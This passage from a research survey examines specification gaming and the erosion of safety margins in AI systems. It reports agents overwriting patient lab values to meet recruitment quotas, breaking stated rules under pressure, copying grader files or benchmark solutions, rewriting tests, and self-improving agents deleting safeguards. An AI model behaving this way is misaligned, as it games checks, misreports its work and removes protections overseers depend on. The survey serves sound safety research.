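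Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, all four scored near the minimum and had no such gap between visible and hidden scores. Afterwards, the largest model earned about 40 visible points on the supervision task but only about 25 hidden ones. In the boat race, the two largest models learned the back-and-forth trick, with about 22 visible points and a hidden score near zero. Full laps would have brought a hidden score of about 50. (Limited computing power meant that the largest model's runs on these two tasks stopped before training had fully settled.)

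The researchers tried several remedies:

- They gave credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts, which made no difference.
- Prompts that encouraged the model to explore delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it.
- A record of the last ten steps, instead of two, did not help the model break the habit.
- A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent.

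Better exploration could hardly have closed these gaps, though Çağatan and Zhao may be right to conclude that the models settle on an easy strategy before they discover the safe one. The shortcut earns more visible reward when nobody is supervising, and the boat trick earns 22 points, almost as many as the 24 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned with proper laps. All the remedies changed how the models searched and left the reward unchanged.

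### Targets that conflict with stated rules

Other researchers test agents that have both a target and explicit safety rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 such scenarios. In one, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial. Under its instructions, it must recruit only patients who meet the medical criteria and invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to keep the trial from being cancelled.

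The database contains 55 patients, of whom 30 are eligible and 25 have a laboratory result just above the limit. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the models tested, treated the 25 results as probable data-entry errors and overwrote them with lower values. This could raise the number of patients who passed the screening script from 30 to 55, although only 30 qualified. The script checks the recorded values, so the proxy leaves out whether those values are true.

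Li and colleagues tested 12 models and used a panel of language models to judge whether each run included a deliberate violation. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, GPT-5.5 had them in 21% of its runs, and Grok 4.20 had the highest rate, at 63%. Across models, agents manipulated data in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in under 5% when preparing a grant renewal with nearly the same steps. Li and colleagues do not report how much the violations raised each target measure, and no human checked the judges' scores.

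*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) reports the share of safety rules that agents followed and the share of goals they reached. Their tasks included travel planning, where a rule might forbid flights even though no train could arrive in time. The table compares both shares under low and high pressure, with the figures for safety rules first.

| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | High pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | High pressure |
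|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 55% | 61% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 47% | 66% | 59% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 33% | 12% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 32% | 13% | 9% |

All five models followed fewer rules under pressure, but only GPT-4o reached noticeably more goals. Jiang and Tang describe the agents as trading safety for success, which fits GPT-4o and perhaps Llama-3-70B. Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety fell the most, and it reached fewer goals. The goal-success score also includes more than completed tasks, because a well-explained refusal counts as a success when a task is impossible.

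Repeating the rules prominently in GPT-4o's instructions did not reduce the drop in safety. Asking GPT-4o to criticize its own plan made the drop slightly larger. Separating the agent's planning component from the signals of urgency reduced GPT-4o's drop from 17 percentage points to 15, and Gemini's from 22 to 13.

### Automated research that trusts its metric

Chandran, Kim and colleagues spent twelve weeks at Amazon running agents that improve machine-learning systems (*AutoResearch at Production Scale*, 2026). An agent changes how a model is trained, runs the experiment and keeps the change if a chosen metric improves.

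One system sorted books into clusters, with smaller clusters inside larger ones. Its main metric, called weighted coherence, was

0.5L₁ + 0.3L₂ + 0.2L₃,

where each L is the average similarity of the books that share a cluster at one of the three levels. Over 15 runs, the best coherence rose from 0.348 to 0.735. The omitted quantity was whether people could use the clusters to browse. The agent discovered that it could raise coherence simply by making more and finer clusters, until many of those at the deeper levels held a single book.

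The researchers responded by limiting the number of levels and adding measures of usability. They wanted coherent clusters that matched genres and had a reasonable median size, but no run met all three criteria. The paper gives no figures for how far cluster size fell. Much of the gain in coherence came from better model designs rather than gaming, and the best result came after a person decided to change the input data.

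Chandran and colleagues use the term "metric fixation" for the agent's failure to check whether coherence was the right thing to measure. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had deliberately prevented the agent from changing the evaluation. They consider it an open problem whether current models could do this check reliably.

An agent on their other system expanded how much of a book catalogue its recommendations covered, although nobody had set coverage as a target. Its metric measured how often recommendations included a customer's next purchase, and the existing method covered only about 17% of the catalogue. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed that the other 83% of books had no representation and designed a way to include them, which increased coverage 5.8-fold. The agent could notice the gap because it had access to coverage statistics. Chandran and colleagues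 think that without them it would have kept optimizing for the covered books indefinitely.

### Safeguards that back each other up

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) study the loss of a safety margin in the strict sense. Some self-improving agents rewrite their own harness, the set of prompts, notes and rules around a fixed language model. An acceptance test then compares the old and new versions on a batch of tasks and keeps the new one if it does better.

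The harness in the main experiment contained four overlapping written safeguards against misusing another person's login details. So and colleagues measured the rate of misuse for every combination of safeguards and called a combination protected if the rate was at most 5%. They defined the margin as the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would raise the rate above 5%. The original harness had a margin of 2.

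As long as one safeguard is enough to prevent the harm, removing another has almost no visible effect. Jens Rasmussen described the same problem in human organizations. To see which acceptance tests would prevent this, the researchers mostly used a controlled procedure that proposed removing one safeguard at a time. The table gives results for four tests, with six runs each. The last column shows what happened when a weaker language model used the final harness.

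| The test accepts a change if | Runs that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse with a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| It solves more tasks and passes a large audit for harm | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| It solves more tasks and would stay protected after losing any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| The gain in tasks solved is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

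The audit for harm worked as designed, since every harness that passed it was safe with the original model. But it measured only present harm, and the margin still fell from 2 to 1.17. The weaker model relied on different safeguards from the original, so some that had looked redundant turned out to be necessary. Switching to stronger models made little difference.

The test in the third row applies the grid operators' N-1 rule to safeguards.

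Losing the safety margin did not improve performance here. The final agents from the test that considered only task success solved 36% of ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for the original. Most of the removals had passed that test because of chance differences between small batches. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, losing the margin raises the score.

A second environment was closer to that model. Its safeguards took up steps that the agent needed for its work. Under a tight step limit, the agent solved 30% of tasks with all the safeguards and 100% with none. A test for statistical significance no longer gave reliable protection, because the gains from removing safeguards were real. With the same model as before, 7 of 12 runs lost protection. Larger test batches can make this worse, since they also detect smaller gains.

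As another remedy, So and colleagues kept the safety text out of the agent's reach. This preserved the margin in the few runs that used it, but it works only if someone can identify all the relevant text. In a separate trial, an existing optimization tool left the wording of every safety rule unchanged but altered other text in ways that led to some misuse with a weaker model.

In most of these experiments, researchers removed the safeguards on purpose, so the results do not show how often real systems lose safeguards. When a language model proposed its own changes, it rarely deleted a whole safeguard and more often loosened the checks inside one.

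### Models that know the rule

Unlike the reward-trained robots, a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, and it can often infer what a designer meant. One could therefore argue that when a language model falsifies a patient's record, the fault lies in its training or instructions and has little to do with an incomplete score. Jiang and Tang take this position, distinguishing their results from reward hacking because the agents had clear rules, recognized them and overrode them anyway.

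The agents seem to know the rules. When Li and colleagues asked models to judge their own runs afterwards, seven of the eleven models with violations recognized at least 82% of them as unethical. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, found the same thing while the agents were still working. They put 12 openly available models in simulated workplaces where the only way to finish a task was to break a rule, such as paying a bill that lacked a second signature. They looked closely at violations of rules in company documents by agents told to keep going until the task was done. In 89% of these cases, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

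Agents' behavior also depends heavily on their instructions. In the same study, agents broke 32% of the rules that appeared in company documents, and 44% when they were also instructed and reminded to finish the task. When the user stated the same rules directly, agents broke 5% without those instructions and reminders and 9% with them. The choice of model matters too. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules under the targets that led Grok 4.20 to break them in most runs. Two of the four grid-planning agents left the spinning reserve alone, although nobody had mentioned it.

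The objection is right that an incomplete target does not by itself determine what a language model will do. But training and an incomplete score may be the same explanation rather than competing ones. If a company rewards a model during training for finishing tasks and seldom checks which rules it broke along the way, the training score is incomplete, however clearly a later instruction states the rule. The benchmarks can't show whether this happened, because their designers did not control how the models were trained.

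The experiments that did control the score are more informative. El and Zou told their models to be truthful and then trained them on an audience's choices, and in most cases the models became more misleading. In the text gridworlds, the smaller models showed a gap between visible and hidden scores only after training on the visible reward. Clearer instructions closed part of a similar gap in a model without this training. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48 without being told the goal.

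A model's understanding of its designers' intent helps least when the optimization happens outside the model. In the experiments on self-improving agents, the original model usually obeyed the safeguards that remained in its harness. The safety margin shrank because the acceptance test compared task results, so a round could remove a safeguard and still pass, leaving the model without that rule in later rounds.

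## Does stronger optimization make the loss worse?

A weak optimizer may never find the policies that use up a safety margin. The theorems on omitted attributes describe the result of complete optimization, and most real systems stop well short of that. A proxy that did no harm in one system could do a lot of harm in a stronger successor if the successor gets closer to complete optimization. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first systematic test of this.

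### Nine flawed rewards

The researchers used four simulated environments: a highway with some self-driving cars, an epidemic, a diabetic patient's blood glucose, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies. For each environment, they wrote flawed proxies for a "true" reward. They trained agents on the proxies and scored the agents on both the proxies and the true reward.

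The proxies have three kinds of flaw:

- Wrong weights. The proxy counts the right things but gives one of them too little weight.
- Wrong concept. The proxy uses a different quantity to stand for what the designers want, such as the average speed of traffic instead of the average commute time.
- Too narrow a scope. The proxy covers only part of the area that matters. A city that monitors speed only on its highways, for example, may push congestion onto local streets.

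The researchers strengthened their agents mainly by making the neural network 100 to 10,000 times larger. The table shows what happened as the networks grew.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | Did true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
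| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalizes harm to health too little | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalizes jerky movement too little | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting instead of points | Concept | No | No |
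| Glucose | Measures health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

In the third row, the policy controls cars that have to merge onto a highway. Smaller networks merged the cars and slightly slowed the other traffic. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to make room, but the average commute became much longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck. Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change in behaviour a phase transition. At a critical network size, the proxy reward rises rapidly and the true reward drops.

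Two of the proxies omit a cost. In the epidemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions before hospitals showed clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward also counted the political cost of acting so early. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk by giving more insulin. An emergency visit costs about $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so the extra insulin would save money only if it prevented at least one visit for about every 4,200 units, and it prevented fewer than that.

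Both results count as losses only under the true reward the researchers chose. A government might welcome early restrictions, and a patient with good insurance might prefer the extra insulin. Neither omitted cost is a safety margin, so the study is better evidence about flawed proxies in general than about margins.

The researchers also strengthened agents in three other ways, testing each in one environment. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had done no harm with the same movement proxy. Giving the self-driving cars finer control of their acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for infection, which gave the epidemic policy better information, had a similar but smaller effect, so in both of these cases the proxy reward alone would not have revealed the loss.

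In the eighth row, by contrast, the true reward rose with the proxy. Agents with larger networks shot less, as the proxy required, but the true reward rose because they also flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints.

### The rise and fall of true value

The rise and fall that longer training produced in Riverraid also occurs in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it for reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, a large "gold" reward model stood in for people, and smaller reward models trained on its choices served as proxies.

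One way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the model's answers from their original distribution, using a standard quantity called KL divergence. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score closely follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α sets how fast the score improves at first and β how fast the improvement wears off. The peak is at d = α/2β.

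With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when the proxy picks from about 150 answers, falls to 0.75 with 22,000 answers, and reaches zero with 24 million. The decline is slow because best-of-n is an inefficient way to search. For reinforcement learning, the formula has β log d in place of βd.

The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores. A larger language model did not make the problem worse. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Optimizing more against a proxy is therefore different from using a more capable system, though people often confuse the two.

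*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, found that the same kind of curve describes methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

More data moves the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as choosing the best of many answers whose true values are random, given a limited number of comparisons. They prove that the expected gain is at most

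σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true values, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data can support a gain of at most 3.9σ if pM is 1,000 and 5.4σ if pM is a million. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 38%. Optimizing much beyond a divergence of log(pM) brings no further gain and risks a decline.

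In both studies, more comparisons help because the gold scores include everything that counts as true value. An omitted safety margin is harder to correct this way. If people compare two power grid plans without ever seeing the reserve, collecting more of their comparisons will not train a reward model to reward it.

### Why true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward can rise at first and then fall. Like Skalse and colleagues' proof, it describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Optimization starts inside the solid and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The true reward rises too, as long as the direction that raises it fastest is less than 90° away. When the path hits a face, it has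 to follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose a factory divides a 9-hour day between production, maintenance and idle time. The proxy gives 2 points for an hour of production and 1 for an hour of maintenance, but the owners actually value production at 1 point an hour and maintenance at 2.

| Hours of production, maintenance, idle time | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
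| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 15 | 12 |
| 9, 0, 0 | 18 | 9 |

Turning idle hours into production raises the proxy fastest, by 2 points an hour, and also raises the true reward. Once no idle hours are left, the only way to raise the proxy is to take hours from maintenance, which adds 1 point an hour to it and subtracts 1 from the true reward.

The proxy's rate of gain therefore gives a warning, which Karwowski and colleagues turn into a rule for stopping early. The designer sets an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, where 0° means that they rank all policies identically. Optimization should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. In the factory, the angle is 60° and the steepest rate is 2 points an hour, so the threshold is about 1.73 points an hour. The proxy gains faster than this in the first stage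 but slower in the second, so the rule stops optimization after the first stage, when the true reward is 12, its highest value on the path.

The rule is cautious because it guards against losses under every true reward within the angle. If the owners valued production at 3 and maintenance at 2, continuing to the end would have raised the true reward from 24 to 27, and stopping early would have forfeited that gain.

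In 30,400 tests on small artificial environments with random rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is in practice.

The rule's main weakness is that it depends on the designer's estimate of the angle θ. If the estimate is too low, the rule may stop optimization too late or never, and the loss can be as bad as with no rule. Designers can estimate θ if they have an expensive way of measuring the true reward, such as expert judgment. But experts who have also overlooked the safety margin will underestimate θ.

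### Reasoning training and thinking time

For language models, stronger optimization can mean more reinforcement learning or more time to think about each task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could solve honestly or with a shortcut. One task was to find certain records in a large server log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 noticed a file that belonged to the grading system and copied the answers from it in two steps.

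The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and their initial training. V3 was then trained mainly on examples to imitate, and R1-Zero mainly with reinforcement learning. V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. At Thaman's sample sizes, 0.6% is only one or two runs, but the gap is much too large to be chance. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

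Harder tasks also led to more exploits. Thaman made versions with the same shortcuts but longer honest solutions, which took a median of 23 steps instead of 12. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, though the second increase is too small to be significant by itself. A model that behaves well on tasks with short honest solutions may therefore behave worse when honest solutions take more steps.

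*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tested eight other situations, such as a sales agent that can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In four pairs of models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The rate rose by 56% from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, a much smaller increase than on Thaman's benchmark, where the rate for R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, was 23 times V3's. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the models without reasoning training sometimes didn't get far enough in the task to reach the exploit.

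The same study varied how long six models could think. All six gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and more thinking reduced gaming in at least one situation for every model. In the sales task, Claude models cheated less with more thinking, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. The two Claude models also had their highest or joint-highest rates when they did no reasoning. Thinking time seems to affect gaming much less than training does.

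### Newer models

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that makes AI benchmarks, covers more recent models. It examines 3,810 successful attempts at benchmark tasks and counts a violation only where there was evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited the test. In SWE-Bench Pro, where agents change real software, the most common exploit was copying the official solution from the project's version history. The table gives the share of passed tasks with a violation.

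| Company | Earlier model | Later model | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

In the first two columns of results, GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 70 tasks where GPT-5.1 had none, and the reverse was true of only one task. This looks like strong evidence that more capable models game more. The last column looks like strong evidence against that, because GPT-6 Astra had 71 fewer violations than GPT-5.6 Sol but passed only 8 fewer tasks. It apparently completed most of the tasks without gaming them.

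Luo and colleagues accept neither reading, and they don't credit better alignment for the fall either. The agents' access to the version history and the internet varied between runs, so a change in the test setup may explain part of the fall.

### Does capability itself cause gaming?

In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban decline to infer a general effect of scale from rates like these, which don't separate the effect of a model's size from those of its training, its instructions or the choice of tasks. The choice of tasks can change the rate a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 68% on SWE-Bench Pro but 13% on Terminal-Bench, another benchmark in the same study. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) generalizes from tests of Claude Opus 4.8 to conclude that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Fable 5, another recent Claude model, had the highest rate in the table above.

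Experiments that train several models on the same flawed reward are a better test of the effect of model size, but their results are mixed. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up exploiting the reward 8% of the time, while models with 7 or 8 billion did so 45% to 50% of the time. *Countdown-Code* (2026) showed models examples of cheating, then trained them on a reward that cheating could satisfy. The cheating rate peaked at 80% to 90% in two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, but stayed near zero in Llama 3.1, which also has 8 billion.

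A system has to find an exploit before it can use it, and greater capability clearly helps with finding it. In *CheatBench* (2026), two earlier agents found fewer of the planted clues than newer ones did. They also acted on fewer of the clues they found, but more capable systems can use exploits more or less often, depending on their training. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had the highest success rate in Thaman's benchmark and used no exploits on the standard tasks. A more capable system may also have less need for a shortcut. In Çağatan and Zhao's boat race, the model that completed proper laps earned more visible reward than the one that cheated.

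This last point gives little reassurance about safety margins. A system can sometimes solve a task honestly instead of copying an answer, but if keeping a margin always lowers the score, getting better at the task gives the system no incentive to keep the margin.

### Gradual and sudden loss

If the loss is gradual, engineers who regularly measure the omitted quantity can see the trend and stop in time. The loss is gradual in Gao and colleagues' curves, and a formula fitted to mild optimization predicted the results of much stronger optimization.

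Extrapolating a trend does not predict a phase transition. Someone who had tested only the smaller neural networks in the traffic simulation would have seen cars merging normally, with no reason to expect that a larger one would stop them. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is not enough and propose comparing new policies with a trusted one. Engineers therefore need to repeat their tests whenever they give a system a larger network, better sensors or finer control, even if the objective is the same.

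Sudden changes can also happen within a single training run. The models in *Countdown-Code* learned to cheat within 100 training steps, so a check every 500 steps could miss the whole change. An early decline in cheating may not last. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models tried to rewrite the tests for their code, failed, and went back to solving the problems properly. After about 25 steps, they started rewriting the tests again and succeeded.

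It may be possible to predict when cheating will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs and found that a model's initial rate of cheating did not determine the timing; other choices, including the order of the training problems, also mattered. Its simulator learned from ten runs of a small model and predicted when at least half of a larger model's attempts would be cheating, with a typical error of 11%. But the simulator needs a detector that already recognizes the cheating, so it can't predict the loss of something nobody measures.

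The loss of a safety margin can look gradual or sudden depending on how it is measured. Suppose the controller in the invented city raises imports a little each week, from 100 MW to 150 MW. An operator who only counts blackouts will see nothing wrong until a line fails and the whole city loses power. The problem is visible earlier to an operator who calculates the load one line would have to carry if the other failed, which rises steadily from 100% to 150% of the line's limit.

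## What do the cases have in common, and what can a catalogue prove?

The grid planners that cut into a spinning reserve and the robot arm that flipped a Lego block are both examples of specification gaming, but only the planners reduced a safety margin. Researchers have collected stories of specification gaming for years, and people often cite the collections as evidence that AI systems exploit whatever their objectives leave out. How strongly they support that claim for safety margins depends on how the stories were chosen and how many involve a safety margin.

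### Three collections

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, started the best-known list in 2018. It is a public spreadsheet, and anyone can suggest an example through an online form. In April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues said it had around 60 examples, some from older lists and some from other researchers. AI Impacts' undated *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* puts the number at over 70. A saved copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. One entry can cover several exploits, so the total depends partly on how people count.

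Many entries summarize published papers, but others rest on a tweet, a YouTube video or a comment on a programming forum. One entry describes an agent that made a key reappear in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and adds that this may be a deliberate feature of the game.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020) collects stories about programs and simulated creatures that evolve inside a computer. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people who ran the experiments supplied the accounts and became co-authors.

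*AI Finds A Way* is a sequel that covers AI more widely. Dharna and colleagues posted a request on social media and also asked researchers who had told them good stories before. Of their 26 anecdotes, 16 are new and the other ten come from interviews, blog posts and papers. The paper mostly leaves out staged tests, where researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will misbehave. This makes the stories more convincing, because hardly any of the experiments were designed to produce the surprise.

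The three totals overlap, so their sum would overstate the number of independent cases. At least 14 of the spreadsheet's 62 entries cite Lehman and colleagues, and six of Dharna and colleagues' anecdotes also appear in the spreadsheet.

### Four features of a lost margin

If an AI system has used up a safety margin because its objective left the margin out, the case should have four features:

- **Trade.** The system can give up some of the omitted quantity for a higher score.
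- **Concealment.** The loss does not show in ordinary operation.
- **Rarity.** The quantity matters mainly in rare or new conditions, such as the failure of a power line.
- **Repair.** Adding the quantity to the objective, with enough weight, would remove the behaviour.

The trade criterion comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which optimization reduces an omitted attribute because raising the score uses resources that the attribute also needs. The concealment and rarity criteria separate safety margins from other things a score can omit, such as the political damage from early restrictions in Pan and colleagues' epidemic simulation, which a government would suffer every time it imposed them. The repair criterion excludes cases of broken simulators, fooled judges and goal misgeneralisation.

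| Case | Trade | Concealment | Rarity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion controller that strained its machine | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably |
| Grid planners that cut into the spinning reserve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Self-improving agents that dropped safeguards to save steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Humanoid robot that moved faster but landed harder | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
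| GPT-4o update that flattered users | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Racing boat that circled for points | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object | No | No | No | No |
| Aircraft-landing program that exploited a calculation error | No | No | No | No |

The fusion controller is the only one of Dharna and colleagues' 26 anecdotes that clearly involves a strained safety margin. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss university EPFL trained it to control a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. EPFL's physicists had spent years perfecting conventional controllers and doubted that a neural network could do the job. The new controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. A human engineer would have known not to use them. The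 physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy, but they asked the team never to use it again because they feared something would eventually break.

Nothing broke, and the stable plasma showed no sign of a problem. The physicists recognized the danger because they knew what the coils were for. The case fits the rarity pattern only partly, because strain can build up with every use and the machine might have failed during a normal experiment. It is also only indirect evidence for repair, because the team stopped the controller from using the coils and retrained it successfully, without testing whether a penalty for strain would have worked. The account comes from a podcast interview with Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, and includes no measurements, so we can't tell how much of the margin the controller used.

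The humanoid is the best evidence that correcting the objective can restore the margin, because researchers trained it both with and without the reward terms that softened its steps. It is a weaker example of a hidden loss of margin, since anyone who measured the contact forces could see them spike. Nobody reran the grid planners' task with the reserve in the instructions. In experiments related to those on the self-improving agents, requiring a spare safeguard preserved the margin in a setting where dropping safeguards brought no real gain.

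### Famous cases that fail

Probably the most famous example of specification gaming comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along a course. The researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

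The boat did give up finishing the race for a higher score, and a large enough reward for finishing would probably have prevented this. But anyone who watched it for a minute could see that it wasn't racing, and the Lego block was plainly not on top of another block. Designers usually find such failures quickly. The chatbot's flattery took a little longer to notice, but users did so within days, and it could do harm in an ordinary conversation.

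The aircraft-landing program exploited a simulator error, though it resembles a lost margin because an engineer would certainly worry about the force on an aircraft. It evolved in the 1990s to bring a simulated aircraft to a stop, and it got a perfect score by creating forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and treated them as zero. The objective already included force, so fixing the problem would have needed better arithmetic rather than another term in the score. Defective physics also explains the hide-and-seek players that surfed on boxes and the walker that hooked its legs together. About 20 of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* similarly depend on a bug or an unrealistic simulation.

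Another entry describes a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalized it when its bumper sensors hit something. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back. The objective included collisions here too, but the sensors didn't detect the ones at the back.

In some cases a system has a hidden flaw that rarely causes failures, but it didn't give up any safety margin to raise its score. In one, neural networks were evolved to sort edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The two kinds alternated in the data, so the networks learned the order instead of what the mushrooms looked like. This would work until someone shuffled the pictures, and then it could be dangerous. The fix is to shuffle the training data.

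Few if any entries in the spreadsheet clearly show a system running down a safety margin, so people who cite the list as evidence about margins are relying on an analogy. The boat and the fusion controller both show that optimization takes no account of what nobody scored, but the boat's designers could see the result, while the controller's designers might easily have missed it.

The choice of repair can be a matter of judgment. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from flawed environments, but they admit that the distinction is fuzzy. In one of their stories, agents that were supposed to win battles in *StarCraft II* learned to run out of the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought well. The researchers fixed this by changing the rules at the area's edge, so Dharna and colleagues classed it as a flaw in the environment. If the researchers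 had added a penalty instead, it would have counted as a flaw in the reward. The useful test is whether adding the omitted quantity to the objective would fix the problem, even if the designers chose another solution.

### Is the pattern peculiar to AI?

Animals can exploit a reward too. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing trash to its handler. The dolphin stored trash in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces to get more fish. This is specification gaming, though it didn't use up a safety margin.

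A theory from economics comes closer. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom study workers who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Suppose a mechanic can spend time on repairs, which the garage counts, or on looking after the tools, which it doesn't, and an hour of either is equally tiring. If the garage pays even a small bonus for each repair, the mechanic can earn more with every hour moved from the tools to the repairs, until the tools get no attention at all.

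In an invented example, the value of a day's work is the hours spent on repairs multiplied by the hours spent on tools. On a fixed wage, the mechanic is willing to work six hours and divides them equally, as the garage asks, so the value is 3 × 3, or 9. With a bonus for repairs, the mechanic works eight hours on repairs and none on tools, so the value is 8 × 0, or zero. Holmström and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract of this simple kind has no bonus, even if the employer can measure the other task perfectly.

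The logic is the same as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, with the mechanic's time as the shared resource. But the remedy depends on people doing a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage and following instructions about how to divide it. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns nothing from a constant reward. Holmström and Milgrom also consider who should own the tools, since a mechanic who owns them bears the cost of neglecting them. The equivalent for an AI system would be to include the condition of the tools in its reward.

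Rasmussen's theory of accidents doesn't depend on anyone being offered a bonus. His 1997 paper describes an organization's work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe operation. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy and workers push it away from overload, and both pushes tend to move it towards the safety limit. Rasmussen argued that disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl came from this kind of drift under cost pressure, not from a chance combination of independent errors.

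In such an organization, many people each find a sensible way to save time or money, often without knowing what the others have done. Together, these savings can remove a safety margin without anyone maximizing a score, as long as the pressure to save is steady and the limit is hard to see.

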